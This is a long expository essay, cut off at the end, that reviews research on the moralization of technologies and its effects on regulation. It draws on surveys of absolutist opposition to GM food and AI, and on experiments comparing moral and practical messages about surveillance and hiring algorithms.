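# What happens to regulation when a technical risk becomes a moral cause

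## Moral causes, technical risks and what makes a rule good

Governments regulate many technologies because they can cause accidents, illness or pollution. People also come to defend or oppose some of these technologies on moral principle, and the resulting laws differ widely in quality. Embryo research and genetically modified crops are two examples. Since 1990, British law has let scientists keep human embryos in the laboratory for up to 14 days of development, and many other countries have adopted the same limit, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body. For more than two decades, the European Union put genetically modified crops through an approval system so demanding that farmers there have grown very few of them. Yet *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) cites scientific bodies that found food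 from these crops no riskier than food from conventionally bred ones. The Union relaxed its rules for some gene-edited plants only in June 2026, according to the European Parliament's announcement, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026).

Both issues raise the question of what people may do to living things. Britain's rule gave permission within a clear limit, while Europe's was closer to a barrier and did not follow the evidence of danger. Moral feeling alone therefore cannot explain how a rule turns out.

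### Risk and moral conviction

A technical risk is a possible harm that people discuss in terms of how likely it is, how large it is and how to reduce it. Moralization is the process by which people come to see an issue as a matter of right and wrong, individually or in public debate. Moral conviction is the degree to which someone says their attitude rests on their beliefs about right and wrong.

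The standard account of moral conviction comes from the psychologist Linda Skitka. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) explains that researchers in this tradition ask people whether an issue is moral to them, rather than deciding in advance which topics are moral. Typically, respondents rate on a five-point scale how far their feelings about an issue are connected to their "core moral beliefs or convictions". The same topic can be a moral matter for one person and a preference for another, and this can change over time. Smoking was once a matter of taste and has become steadily more moralized. Early American restrictions on abortion owed more to medical licensing, and to doctors' wish to keep out midwives and homeopaths, than to morality.

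Skitka's theory distinguishes moral convictions from preferences and conventions. A person who prefers tea tolerates coffee drinkers. A person who thinks it wrong to drive on the left in the United States accepts that it is fine in Britain, because the rule only coordinates traffic. Someone who holds a moral conviction thinks it is objectively true and applies everywhere. Across 21 issues in three studies, the strength of moral conviction correlated at 0.50 with seeing one's position as objectively true and at 0.44 with seeing it as universal (1 would be a perfect correlation).

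Moral convictions are also independent of authority, and this matters most for regulation. In 2006, when the US Supreme Court upheld states' power to legalize physician-assisted suicide, people's moral conviction on the issue was a better predictor of whether they accepted the ruling than their earlier opinion of the Court. In another experiment that Skitka and colleagues describe, some participants had a say in which charity would receive a donation and others did not. Those with strong convictions about abortion judged the fairness of the choice only by whether the charity shared their position. A regulator normally defends an unpopular decision by pointing to the hearings, the evidence and the right of appeal, but this does little to persuade people with strong convictions on the matter.

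Such people also dislike compromise and are more willing to act. An analysis pooling 39,085 cases linked moral conviction to more voting and activism, equally on the left and the right. So moral conviction makes a bargain difficult, but it can also supply the votes to pass a law. However, most of these findings are correlations among individuals, and they do not show what kind of law a legislature will write.

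"Moralized" can describe three different situations. Many members of the public may hold an issue with moral conviction. Officials or experts may give moral reasons for a rule, whether or not the public feels strongly about it. Or organized people may campaign, which makes the issue a moral cause. The 14-day limit on human embryo research began with an expert committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, which proposed it in 1984. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) recalls that Warnock defended a fixed number on the practical ground that "everyone can count up to 14". The school strikes over climate that Greta Thunberg began in 2018 are a movement, which had brought out an estimated 1.6 million students by March 2019. A survey showing strong public conviction is not evidence that a movement exists.

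### Values that people refuse to trade

Moral conviction is compatible with weighing costs and benefits, and can require it, as when someone believes the government is morally obliged to save as many lives as possible. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997), by contrast, examines values that people will not trade against others, especially money. It proposes that these protected values come from rules about actions rather than concern about outcomes. This would explain why people with a protected value for forests tend to call destroying a small forest just as bad as destroying a large one, and why they refuse to buy shares in a logging company even when the purchase would change nothing.

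Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied the social side of the same refusal in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. They define a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that even comparing it with ordinary goods is an offence. On their account, observers condemn an official who merely considers such a trade, and condemn more strongly the longer the official thinks about it, even if the official finally refuses. This is awkward for an agency whose job includes putting a figure on deaths avoided. However, Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with such trades once someone presents them as routine or as a tragic choice.

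Psychologists call this kind of refusal consequence-insensitive opposition when people apply it to a whole technology. Inbar, Scott and Rozin identified it in *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (2019) by asking people whether they agreed that genetic engineering of plants and animals should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested how firmly people hold such positions by asking 49 people to imagine that they were US regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The harms ranged from rare stomach aches to the extinction of several species, and their probability from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million. For each pairing of a harm with a benefit, participants could also say that the wheat was acceptable only if it caused no harm,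 or unacceptable even then. Where they had taken one of these absolute positions and the benefit was certain, they still approved the wheat 43% of the time at the lowest probability of harm and 7.5% at the highest. Where they had taken neither, they approved it about 86% and 34% of the time.

Baron and Leshner's conclusion that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held" may be premature. In their first experiment, interviewers asked 50 students to think of benefits that might justify breaking a protected value, and only about 10% of the absolute answers changed. The participants who regulated the imaginary wheat were also paid internet volunteers, who had no allies to disappoint or campaign to lose. The experiments do show that people sometimes revise an absolute answer they gave on a questionnaire.

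### The value judgement inside a risk rule

Moral rules and technical rules can't be neatly separated. In *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk*, a 2012 handbook chapter, the philosopher Sabine Roeser reviews work by the psychologist Paul Slovic, who found that laypeople estimate yearly deaths from a technology about as well as experts do. The two groups still disagree about how risky the technology is, because experts mostly mean yearly deaths, while laypeople also consider whether those exposed had a choice, who benefits, and whether the harm would come all at once. Roeser argues that these are legitimate moral concerns, and that an expert who leaves them out is also taking a moral position, one close to the utilitarian view that only the total of good and bad results counts.

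Every rule about risk therefore contains a value judgement, and the important difference between rules is how they use it. The judgement can set a weight in the calculation, as when a regulator counts children's deaths more heavily than adults'. It can limit what the calculation is allowed to decide, as when the law requires consent however much others would benefit. It can also settle whether the activity as a whole is right or wrong, in which case no calculation is needed.

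In The Philosophers' Magazine, Roeser writes that governments can go wrong by dismissing public emotion as ignorance or by giving in to it without discussion. Roeser's example of giving in is Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident, though Germans had by then been arguing about reactors for decades. Roeser proposes open deliberation about the emotions and the values behind them, expecting that people who feel heard will make concessions. Skitka's charity experiment gives some reason to doubt this. People thought it fairer to have a say, but having one did not reconcile those with strong convictions to a result they thought wrong.

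### A worked example

Suppose a regulator permits an activity if its benefit, *B*, is greater than its expected harm, which is the probability of a disaster, *p*, multiplied by the size of the disaster, *H*. If *B* is $1 million and *H* is $10 billion, the break-even probability is *B*/*H*, or 1 in 10,000.

| Probability of disaster | Expected harm (*p* × *H*) | Regulator who weighs | Consequence-insensitive opponent | Expected effect of a ban |
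|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | Prohibits | Prohibits | Saves $9 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | Permits | Prohibits | Loses $900,000 |

Even this simple formula contains value judgements. It puts a dollar value on deaths, leaves out who dies, and counts a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 million.

If the probability really is 1 in 100,000, the opponent's rigidity loses $900,000 each time the activity comes up. But regulators only ever have an estimate of the true probability. Suppose the estimate is 1 in 100,000, but there is a chance, *q*, that the scientists have missed something and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. Permission then gains $900,000 with probability 1 − *q* and loses $9 million with probability *q*. The expected gain and loss are equal when *q* is 1 in 11, so if the chance of such a mistake is above about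 9%, prohibition is the better choice, even though the best single estimate favours permission.

A careful regulator who allowed for the chance of error would also prohibit, without needing a protected value. A rigid rule does better only when regulators would otherwise trust a single number or give in to pressure. The company that earns the $1 million will seldom have to pay for a $10 billion disaster, so it could profitably spend up to $1 million on getting the official estimate below 1 in 10,000. A flat prohibition doesn't depend on an estimate that the company could influence, although the company can still lobby for repeal. Baron and Leshner cite a related argument, made by utilitarian philosophers since Mill, that people who cannot reliably recognize justified exceptions to a rule do better to allow none. Their example is terrorism, since nearly every terrorist believes that this case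 is the exception.

But a rigid rule protects nobody when officials have overestimated the danger. It can also do harm by pushing people to a substitute. If a ban leads them to use something with an expected harm of $12 million and no greater benefit, the ban is a mistake even at 1 in 1,000.

### Four tests for a rule

The first thing to look for in a rule is durability. A durable rule is revised where needed but keeps its core through changes of government and new evidence, so companies, laboratories and patients can plan around it. Durability alone doesn't make a rule good, because a bad ban can also last. Its supporters may see any amendment as a betrayal, and people who would have benefited from the banned product may never know it.

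A rule is well targeted if its scope includes what is dangerous and excludes what is not. A misdirected ban misses the hazard, blocks harmless uses, or does both. Targeting depends largely on what triggers the rule. Process-based rules apply because of how a thing was made, and product-based rules because of what the finished thing is like. If two plants are genetically alike and the law restricts only the one from a laboratory, the restriction is based on something other than the plant's danger. Targeting is harder to judge when the objection is to the act itself rather than to the risk of an accident, as with embryos in a dish. In such cases, one can ask only whether the legal line matches the reason its defenders give for it.

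A rule also needs a recognized way to change it when the facts change, without reopening the whole dispute. When Parliament set the 14-day limit, nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. Scientists now can, and both the regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics favour a longer limit. Thompson, in *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, adds that scientific possibility is not enough reason to change the law, since ethics and public acceptance count too. A good revision procedure has to take account of both the science and these other considerations, without making change so easy that each new majority undoes the work of the last.

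Polarization is the sorting of opinion into hostile camps, usually along party lines. It differs from ordinary disagreement, which may cut across parties. A country can also moralize a practice without polarizing over it, as when nearly all its citizens condemn the practice. Polarization threatens the other qualities of a rule because a change of government then puts the whole rule at risk, and admitting an error helps the other side.

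### What the evidence can show

Surveys record how many people say they hold a moral position, and who they are, but the answers depend on the wording, and respondents do not have to act on them. Experiments on messages can show that one way of presenting an issue changes people's answers more than another, but they usually measure the change within minutes and leave out opponents' replies. Case histories follow an issue over decades and show who acted and in what order. They cannot show what would have happened if the same people had used different arguments. Studies that compare health, costs or research before and after a rule, or between places with and without it, come closest to measuring its effects, provided the periods or places were otherwise alike.

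The cases with the richest records are recombinant DNA (the joining of genetic material from different organisms), embryo research, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and vaccines. They are not a random sample, because historians and social scientists studied them largely because people had fought over them or because the settlement was remarkable. Technologies that drew a few moral objections, received a sensible rule and dropped out of the news left much less to study. The famous cases can therefore show that a given outcome is possible and how it came about, but counting the good and bad outcomes among them would be a poor way to estimate the odds for the next technology.

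## Surveys of people who would ban a technology whatever its effects

Psychologists who study whether people would ban a technology whatever its effects have mainly asked about genetically modified (GM) food, and have recently begun to ask the same questions about AI. In each country they have surveyed, most opponents of GM food say they would prohibit it however great its benefits. Psychologists disagree about whether to take that answer literally.

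### How the questions sort people

In June and July 2013, Scott, Inbar and Rozin surveyed 1,022 Americans who matched the population in age, gender and income. They dropped those who failed two attention checks, which left 859. Participants said whether they agreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals, adapted from Baron and Spranca's work on protected values. The first was "I do not oppose this." The others were that it should be prohibited however great the benefits and minor the risks, that allowing a little of it is as wrong as allowing twice as much, and that it would be wrong even in a country where everyone accepted it.

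Scott and colleagues sorted people by their answers to the first two statements. Supporters agreed with the first and rejected the second. People who rejected both were ordinary opponents, who might accept the technology if its benefits were large enough. Those who rejected the first and agreed with the second were "absolutist", or consequence-insensitive, opponents. The researchers excluded 56 people who contradicted themselves by agreeing with both. Of the remaining 803 people, 515 (64%) were opponents, and 366 of these (71%) were consequence-insensitive. Four in five participants gave the same answer to the last three statements, so sorting people by the third and fourth instead made little difference.

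The categories are crude. A "supporter" may not care either way, and someone who objects to engineering animals but not maize has to give one answer for both. Many participants had probably thought little about the subject. In another 2013 survey, which Scott and colleagues cite, 54% of Americans said they knew very little or nothing about biotechnology. Scott and colleagues take firm opinions despite little knowledge as a sign that the opinions rest on moral values, but it could also mean that some people made up a firm answer on the spot.

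Opposition was not strongly linked to political ideology in this survey or in other national ones. Americans had therefore moralized GM food, at least by this measure, without polarizing over it.

### France, Germany and the United States

*Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) reports a later survey of 1,599 people in nationally representative samples from three countries. Among opponents, 93.1% in France, 87.4% in Germany and 81.3% in the United States would ban the technology whatever its effects. Inbar and colleagues presented almost identical figures at a conference in November 2019, so the answers are probably at least seven years old. The table combines the conference figures with the published shares and adds the 2013 survey.

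| Sample | Do not oppose | Oppose, but might accept | Would prohibit regardless | Last group as share of opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2013 | 36% | 19% | 46% | 71% |
| United States, later survey | 35% | 12% | 53% | 81.3% |
| Germany | 17% | 10% | 73% | 87.4% |
| France | 9% | 6% | 85% | 93.1% |

The French and Americans differ more in how many people oppose the technology at all than in how rigid the opponents are.

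Consequence-insensitive opponents also differed from other opponents in ways that fit a moral belief. More of them said that the amount did not matter and that the practice would be wrong everywhere. They considered the issue more important personally, and were less willing to eat GM food and more willing to support restrictions and take part in activism. But people who strongly oppose something for any reason would probably show most of these traits.

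*Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* (Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof, 2023), a German survey of 636 people, helps to distinguish strength of opinion from rigidity. Of those surveyed, 76% opposed GM plants for human consumption. Moderate opponents agreed with an average of 1.97 of the three absolutist statements and strong opponents with 2.65, so the statements partly measure strength of opinion.

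Jauernig and colleagues also gave supporters three mirror-image statements, such as that GM plants should be allowed no matter how great the risks and how small the benefits. Supporters agreed with an average of 1.42 of them. Hardly anyone can really want food to be sold no matter how dangerous it is, so some supporters must have agreed just to emphasise that they were in favour. But opponents scored higher than supporters who held their view equally strongly, so emphasis doesn't fully explain the answers.

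Most opponents do not ignore consequences in general. Jauernig and colleagues also asked participants about a runaway trolley that would kill five workers unless someone diverted it towards one. About 67% of opponents accepted diverting it, compared with 79% of supporters.

### The dispute over harm and disgust

Scott and colleagues thought that disgust explained much of the absolute opposition. They asked participants to imagine someone eating GM tomatoes, apples, tuna or milk, and to rate their disgust from 1 to 9. Absolute opponents averaged 5.48, other opponents 4.42 and supporters 2.62. Anger also distinguished opponents from supporters, but when the researchers considered both emotions together, only disgust distinguished absolute opponents from other opponents.

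Disgust was a much weaker predictor of support for legal restrictions. Scott and colleagues asked about five, including a ban on all sales. In their original analysis, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk went with a rise of 0.55 standard deviations in support for restrictions, while the same rise in disgust went with a rise of 0.12.

In a critique titled *No Absolutism Here*, Gray and Schein (2016) reanalysed the same data, adding anger to the model, and looked separately at the 366 people who had said that consequences made no difference. In this group, the coefficient for perceived risk was 0.56, while the one for disgust was 0.08 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Perceived risk predicted the views of these supposed absolutists better than those of the other participants, for whom the coefficient was 0.41. This is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of their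 answers, because someone who would ban GM food regardless of its risks should want strict rules even if they think the risks are small.

Gray and Schein's headline claim, that harm predicts moral judgement 30 times better than disgust does, is less convincing. They appear to get such ratios by squaring the coefficients, but a squared coefficient gives a factor's share of the variation only when the factors are unrelated. Disgust and anger usually rise and fall together, so including both in a model can make each look weak.

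Gray and Schein also argue that opponents of GM food reject the question's premise that benefits could outweigh harms, since they believe the food causes cancer or ruins the environment. Nearly everyone would likewise say that child prostitution should be prohibited however great its benefits, but they would say so because of the harm to children, and would refuse to imagine benefits that outweighed it. Gray and Schein looked for a pamphlet, book or website that condemned GM food while admitting its benefits, and found none.

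In the 2016 survey, Scott and colleagues asked the same participants about fishing in a way that kills dolphins, and 72% would have prohibited it regardless of the benefits. They made up 77% of those who opposed it, a higher proportion than for GM food. The obvious objection to such fishing is the harm to dolphins, so wanting to prohibit something regardless of its benefits doesn't show that someone is indifferent to harm.

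The original researchers rejected the critique in a reply, *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty*. Their 2016 paper already contained a good defence, which was that disliking a technology tends to make people judge it riskier. Perceived risk may therefore be a result of opposition rather than its cause, and the correlation can't show which. But the same problem applies to disgust, since people may feel disgusted by a food because they already disapprove of it.

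Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) questioned whether the emotion was disgust. Inbar and Scott (2018), in *People respond to GM food with disgust more than fear*, say that Royzman and colleagues replicated the link between disgust sensitivity and negative attitudes but argued, using more finely divided scales, that fear was the main emotion. Inbar and Scott call those scales theoretically and statistically questionable and report direct evidence for disgust. The original survey is also open to criticism because one test made participants choose between disgust and anger, which left no suitable answer for people who felt worried or felt nothing. People also use "disgusting" for anything they disapprove of.

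*Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* argues for the simpler explanation that people oppose GM food because they think it is unsafe and doubt its value.

The surveys show that a large group of people describe their opposition as unconditional, and that this group is more committed than other opponents. They don't show that these people are indifferent to harm, and the role of disgust remains uncertain. A regulator would need to know which opponents believe the food is dangerous and which believe nobody has the right to make it, because credible evidence of safety might eventually persuade the first group but doesn't address the second group's objection. Both groups can agree with the same survey statement, so the 71% is better treated as an upper limit on principled opposition than as an estimate of it. Baron and Leshner's imaginary regulators often approved a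 wheat they had called unacceptable, which is another reason to expect the true figure to be lower.

### The same questions about AI

The psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues applied these methods to AI in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that has grown from two studies to four. They first examined 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that moral language was about as common in headlines about AI as in those about GM food and vaccines. Headlines are an indirect measure of public conviction, however, because a headline about a fraudster who used a chatbot may use moral words to condemn the fraud rather than the technology.

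De Mello and colleagues then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% opposed them, depending on the use. Most opponents said their view did not depend on the consequences or the amount of use, and that the practice would be wrong everywhere. People who oppose AI whatever its consequences therefore make up at most 44% of Americans for the least popular use and 6% for the most accepted. For GM food, the equivalent share was already 46% in 2013. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, with two studies, reports that most participants did not oppose using AI. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, introducing Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), likewise calls the people who moralize AI a loud minority.

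In their final study, De Mello and colleagues brought back some of the survey participants 75 and 573 days later to do a task in which using AI would have benefited them. Those who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42% less. This is better evidence than another questionnaire because it records behaviour long after the original answers. But people who distrust AI's accuracy, or have little practice with it, might both score higher and use it less, so the study doesn't show that moral belief caused the difference.

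Other researchers have found people more sensitive to consequences. Simon Friis and James Riley, of Harvard Business School, tried to separate objections to AI's performance, which should fade as AI improves, from objections of principle, which should persist. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reproduces an abstract that describes 23,570 ratings covering 940 occupations. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that the 2,357 respondents accepted automation for about 30% of occupations today, and for 58% when they imagined AI that was cheaper and more effective than a person.

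Better performance removed the objection for about 40% of the occupations that people had wanted to protect. Berkman Klein Center's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) attributes the resistance to doubts about feasibility rather than to ethics, but such doubts can explain only part of it. The remaining resistance need not all be a matter of principle either, because cheaper and better AI would not reassure someone worried about unemployment.

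Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. Five perceived qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability) predicted 91.4% of the variation in how acceptable the uses were. Risk and benefit both contributed, as did qualities that have more to do with principle. The result explains why some uses are more acceptable than others, but it doesn't show whether a given person would change their mind.

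Some surveys ask only whether people object in principle. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) asked people in nine countries whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control and whether autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable. It acknowledges that such questions are poorly suited to testing whether opposition depends on results. Someone who agrees that the weapons are unacceptable might think differently if they killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, but the researchers would have had to ask about that case to find out.

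### Are opponents of AI rationalizing?

De Mello and colleagues found that people who moralized AI usually gave practical reasons for their position. They also found that people who opposed one use of AI tended to oppose others, and that a single underlying factor best explained these attitudes. A two-study version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* concluded that moral attitudes come first and shape "later rationalizations" about AI's effects.

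The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. A single factor shows that attitudes go together, but not whether the attitudes or the reasons for them came first. The same pattern would appear if people had reasoned their way to one general belief, such as that AI companies are untrustworthy. The pattern may also be incomplete, because the same version reports that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits in only three of the four uses it covered: AI-generated art, AI companionship and legal AI.

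Practical arguments don't prove that someone is hiding a moral intuition, since people with practical concerns use them too. Gray and Schein treated talk of harm by opponents of GM food as evidence that harm was their real concern, while de Mello and colleagues treat similar talk about AI as a cover for something else. Survey answers alone can't show which reading is right. A better test would record each person's stated reason, give a random half of the participants convincing evidence against theirs, and check whether their opposition weakened or they just gave a new reason. A new reason would still be ambiguous, because many people have several reasons and mention only one at a time.

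Someone who would ban a technology whatever its effects isn't necessarily reasoning badly, either. They may have thought carefully and concluded that some decisions belong to human beings. According to Inzlicht, de Mello agrees that such a position on AI could be reasonable, and in her essay she asks whether it actually is. The abstract of the four-study version no longer mentions rationalization, and the evidence much better supports its conclusion that resistance is "partly moral in nature".

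### From opinions to rules

None of these surveys shows that governments adopt rules because people would ban a technology whatever its effects. In 2013, almost half of Americans said they would prohibit genetic engineering of plants and animals regardless of its benefits, yet Scott and colleagues note that many packaged foods in American shops contained GM maize or soybeans.

France and Germany have more opponents and stricter rules, which fits the idea that opinion drives law. But three countries are a small sample, and law could also shape opinion. Jauernig and colleagues date Germany's restrictive law on genetic engineering to 1990, decades before their survey. Germans who grew up with almost no GM crops around them may have assumed there was a good reason to keep them out.

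Respondents can also agree with a statement in a questionnaire without giving anything up. Jauernig and colleagues asked opponents whether they would give €5 to an organization campaigning against GM plants. Only 35% of opponents, about a quarter of the whole sample, said yes, and the donation was hypothetical. To show that opinion produced a rule, researchers would need a record of opinion from before the rule existed and evidence that campaigners or voters had used that opinion to influence the officials who wrote the law.

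## Experiments on moral and practical messages

Randomly assigning people to read a moral or a practical argument lets researchers test whether moral arguments make people inflexible, which surveys can't separate from the possibility that inflexible people prefer moral arguments. In the main experiments of this kind on new technologies, the two types of argument were about equally persuasive. The moral ones also made people surer that the issue was a matter of right and wrong and, on some measures, less willing to compromise.

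### Surveillance and hiring software

In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (2022), Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues tried to turn Americans against two technologies. Their first experiment, with 2,151 people, concerned crime-surveillance technology. The second and third, with 1,590 and 1,015 people, concerned algorithms that help employers decide whom to hire. They recruited all the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

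In the first two experiments, participants read a neutral description of the technology, then rated their support for it and how closely their position was connected to their core moral beliefs. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned them to groups. One group reread the neutral description, while the others read it with an objection and a factual example added. The moral objections to surveillance concerned either harm or the loss of liberty, and the one to hiring algorithms concerned harm and unfairness. The practical objections were that the technology was expensive and inefficient. Everyone then answered the same questions again. The third experiment repeated the hiring messages in a single sitting, without the earlier round of questions.

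The researchers reported their results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means about 58% of one group score above the other group's average, and a *d* of 0.8 means about 79% do. The table compares each message with the neutral description, so a negative number means a lower average score than the neutral group's.

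| Experiment | Message | Support for the technology | Moral conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Surveillance | Moral (harm) | −0.44 | +0.24 |
| | Moral (liberty) | −0.42 | +0.16 |
| | Practical | −0.43 | −0.10 |
| 2. Hiring | Moral (harm and fairness) | −0.44 | +0.22 |
| | Practical | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| 3. Hiring, one sitting | Moral (harm and fairness) | −0.78 | +0.55 |
| | Practical | −0.67 | −0.20 |

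All seven messages reduced support, and within each experiment the moral and practical ones reduced it by similar amounts. The moral messages raised moral conviction and the practical ones lowered it, although the small drop after the practical message about surveillance could have been chance (*p* = 0.08). The effects were largest in the third experiment, perhaps because its participants had not committed to an answer a week earlier.

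In the third experiment, the practical message lowered readers' moral conviction but strengthened their opposition. They became more certain of their position (*d* = 0.20), and their attitudes became more extreme (*d* = 0.44).

Kodapanakkal and colleagues also did exploratory work on the reasons behind these effects. The moral messages about hiring made people angrier and more disgusted than the neutral description did, but the practical ones did not. The practical message made people think more about financial cost, and those who thought more about cost had lower moral conviction. These findings fit a result the team cites from the political scientist Scott Clifford's *How Emotional Frames Moralize and Polarize Political Attitudes* (2019), in which emotional messages moralized attitudes more than a control message did. But Van Zant and Moore (2015) found no difference in moralization when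 they compared moral, pragmatic and ambiguous justifications for policies. Kodapanakkal's team suggests that those messages were too short to have an effect.

The researchers counted harm as a moral theme and cost as a practical one. This is the most awkward feature of the experiments for regulators, because a safety agency's warning that a machine could injure people would count as a moral message. None of the messages described a technical risk in full, with its probability, its size and ways of reducing it. The experiments therefore show what happens when critics talk about harm and injustice instead of expense, but not whether a sober estimate of danger raises moral conviction as much as a denunciation does. One clue is that the moral and practical messages about hiring both made people think the technology was riskier, but only the moral ones raised moral conviction. People can evidently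 come to see more risk in something without seeing it as more of a moral issue.

### Willingness to compromise

The third experiment also measured compromise, in three ways. Participants read about two mayoral candidates who shared their view of hiring algorithms. One would vote against any proposal that did not match that view, and the other would make concessions in return for gains elsewhere. Participants then read about two workplace managers who differed in the same way. Finally, they played a bargaining game for money against someone with the opposite view. Each player chose one of six policies, ranging from full use of the algorithm to none, and they reached a deal only if both chose the same one. The researchers measured compromise in the game by the share of the payoff that a participant's choice would give the opponent.

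In the game, people who read the moral message offered less than those who read the neutral description, though the effect was small (*d* = −0.16). If half of the neutral group were willing to make a particular concession, about 44% of the moral group would be. The moral message also raised support for the uncompromising candidate, by 0.22 compared with the neutral description and 0.16 compared with the practical message.

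Support for the compromising candidate did not differ reliably between the groups. The moral message made people more willing to work with the uncompromising manager than the neutral description did (*d* = 0.15), but a similar difference between the moral and practical messages was not statistically significant. People were less willing to work with the compromising manager after the moral message than after the practical one (*d* = −0.25). The experiment therefore gives some evidence that moral messages discourage compromise, but the practical message did not make people more flexible than the neutral description did, either in the game or in their support for the compromising candidate and manager.

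Even the evidence about moral messages is fragile. Kodapanakkal and colleagues reported ten comparisons for compromise, of which five were statistically significant. Three of those five, including the result in the game, were only just significant, with *p*-values between 0.038 and 0.049. The researchers had predicted that moral messages would reduce compromise, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but a repeat of the experiment could easily find a smaller effect.

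### Moral conviction in real disputes

In *No Compromise*, the political scientist Timothy Ryan (2017) studied established political issues and concluded that moralized attitudes lead citizens to oppose compromises, punish politicians who make them and give up material gains. Ryan measured people's moral conviction rather than assigning it at random, so his findings, including those from the study that used real money, are correlations and do not establish that moralized attitudes cause these responses.

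Ryan's 2014 dissertation, also titled *No Compromise*, describes the research in more detail. In one study, 217 students and 472 online workers gave their views on five issues, including same-sex marriage and Social Security, the US public pension system, and then judged a plausible compromise on each. Approval of the compromise was 12 to 15 points lower, on a 100-point scale, at the highest level of moral conviction than at the lowest. It was about 19 points lower for the most extreme views than for the least extreme, while having a personal stake made no detectable difference. Ryan compared each person's answers across issues, so party loyalty or a stubborn temperament cannot explain the pattern. A person might still have had better reasons to reject the compromise on the issues they moralized.

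In another study, of 1,345 Americans, Ryan offered participants up to $4 if a campaign group that opposed their view on Social Security received up to $5. The share who took nothing was 65% when the group was the Tea Party Patriots, which is conservative, and 44% when it was a progressive group. People with stronger moral convictions tended to accept less, but the link was weak, with *p*-values between 0.05 and 0.08 depending on which other factors Ryan controlled for. Refusing the money is also an imperfect sign of refusing compromise, since a person could reasonably decide that getting $4 was not worth giving $5 to an organization they thought harmful.

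For *Varieties of Values*, Jung and Clifford (2024) asked a representative sample of Americans how far they saw each of 21 values in moral terms. Values that help people cooperate, such as care and benevolence, scored highest, and self-regarding ones, such as achievement and stimulation, scored lowest. The survey included a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of an imaginary person to see which ones change respondents' reactions. Disagreement over a value produced more hostility and social distance when the value was highly moralized. The experiment randomized the disagreement, but not how moral each value seemed. It also measured personal dislike, which can contribute to polarization between parties but is not the same thing.

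### When moral arguments help

Someone who already holds a moral position may ignore a practical argument. In *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* (2019), Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty found that practical objections to recycling persuaded people who did not see it as a moral issue but failed with those who did. Moral objections could persuade the second group. Kodapanakkal and colleagues, who cite this study, found in their experiments that practical messages worked even though participants' average moral conviction started at 4.65 to 5 on a seven-point scale. Opinions about unfamiliar software are probably easier to change than opinions about a household habit.

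The psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer have used moral arguments to win over political opponents. Their method, moral reframing, presents a position through values the audience already holds. In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), they changed American conservatives' opinions on same-sex marriage by describing same-sex couples as "proud and patriotic Americans". If such messages bring both parties to the same position, they can reduce polarization even while moral conviction rises. In their first experiment, Kodapanakkal and colleagues expected people whose attitudes rested on harm or liberty to respond most to the message that matched, but found no evidence of this. The result is evidence against the idea that closely matching messages to people's values helps on a new technology, but the experiment didn't directly test persuasion across party lines.

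Moral arguments may also persuade some opponents of genetically modified food who say that consequences are irrelevant. In the 2019 conference presentation that reported their survey of three countries, Inbar and colleagues described trying to change these opponents' minds. A moral counter-argument changed the minds of 31%, compared with between 9% and 18% for arguments about safety, naturalness and playing God. But the presentation shows no group that received no argument, and some people change their answers whenever researchers ask twice, so the arguments may not have caused all of these changes.

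Moral conviction is also associated with voting and activism, so a campaign that avoids moral language might motivate its supporters less. Kodapanakkal's team acknowledges this benefit of moral language but did not test whether readers of the practical messages became less willing to campaign. A trade-off between mobilizing supporters and keeping them open to compromise is plausible, but none of these experiments measured both.

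### Messages about the risks of AI

Most experiments on AI have measured which dangers worry people. People have long disputed whether warnings of human extinction distract the public from present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items on one topic (catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits), while a control group read none.

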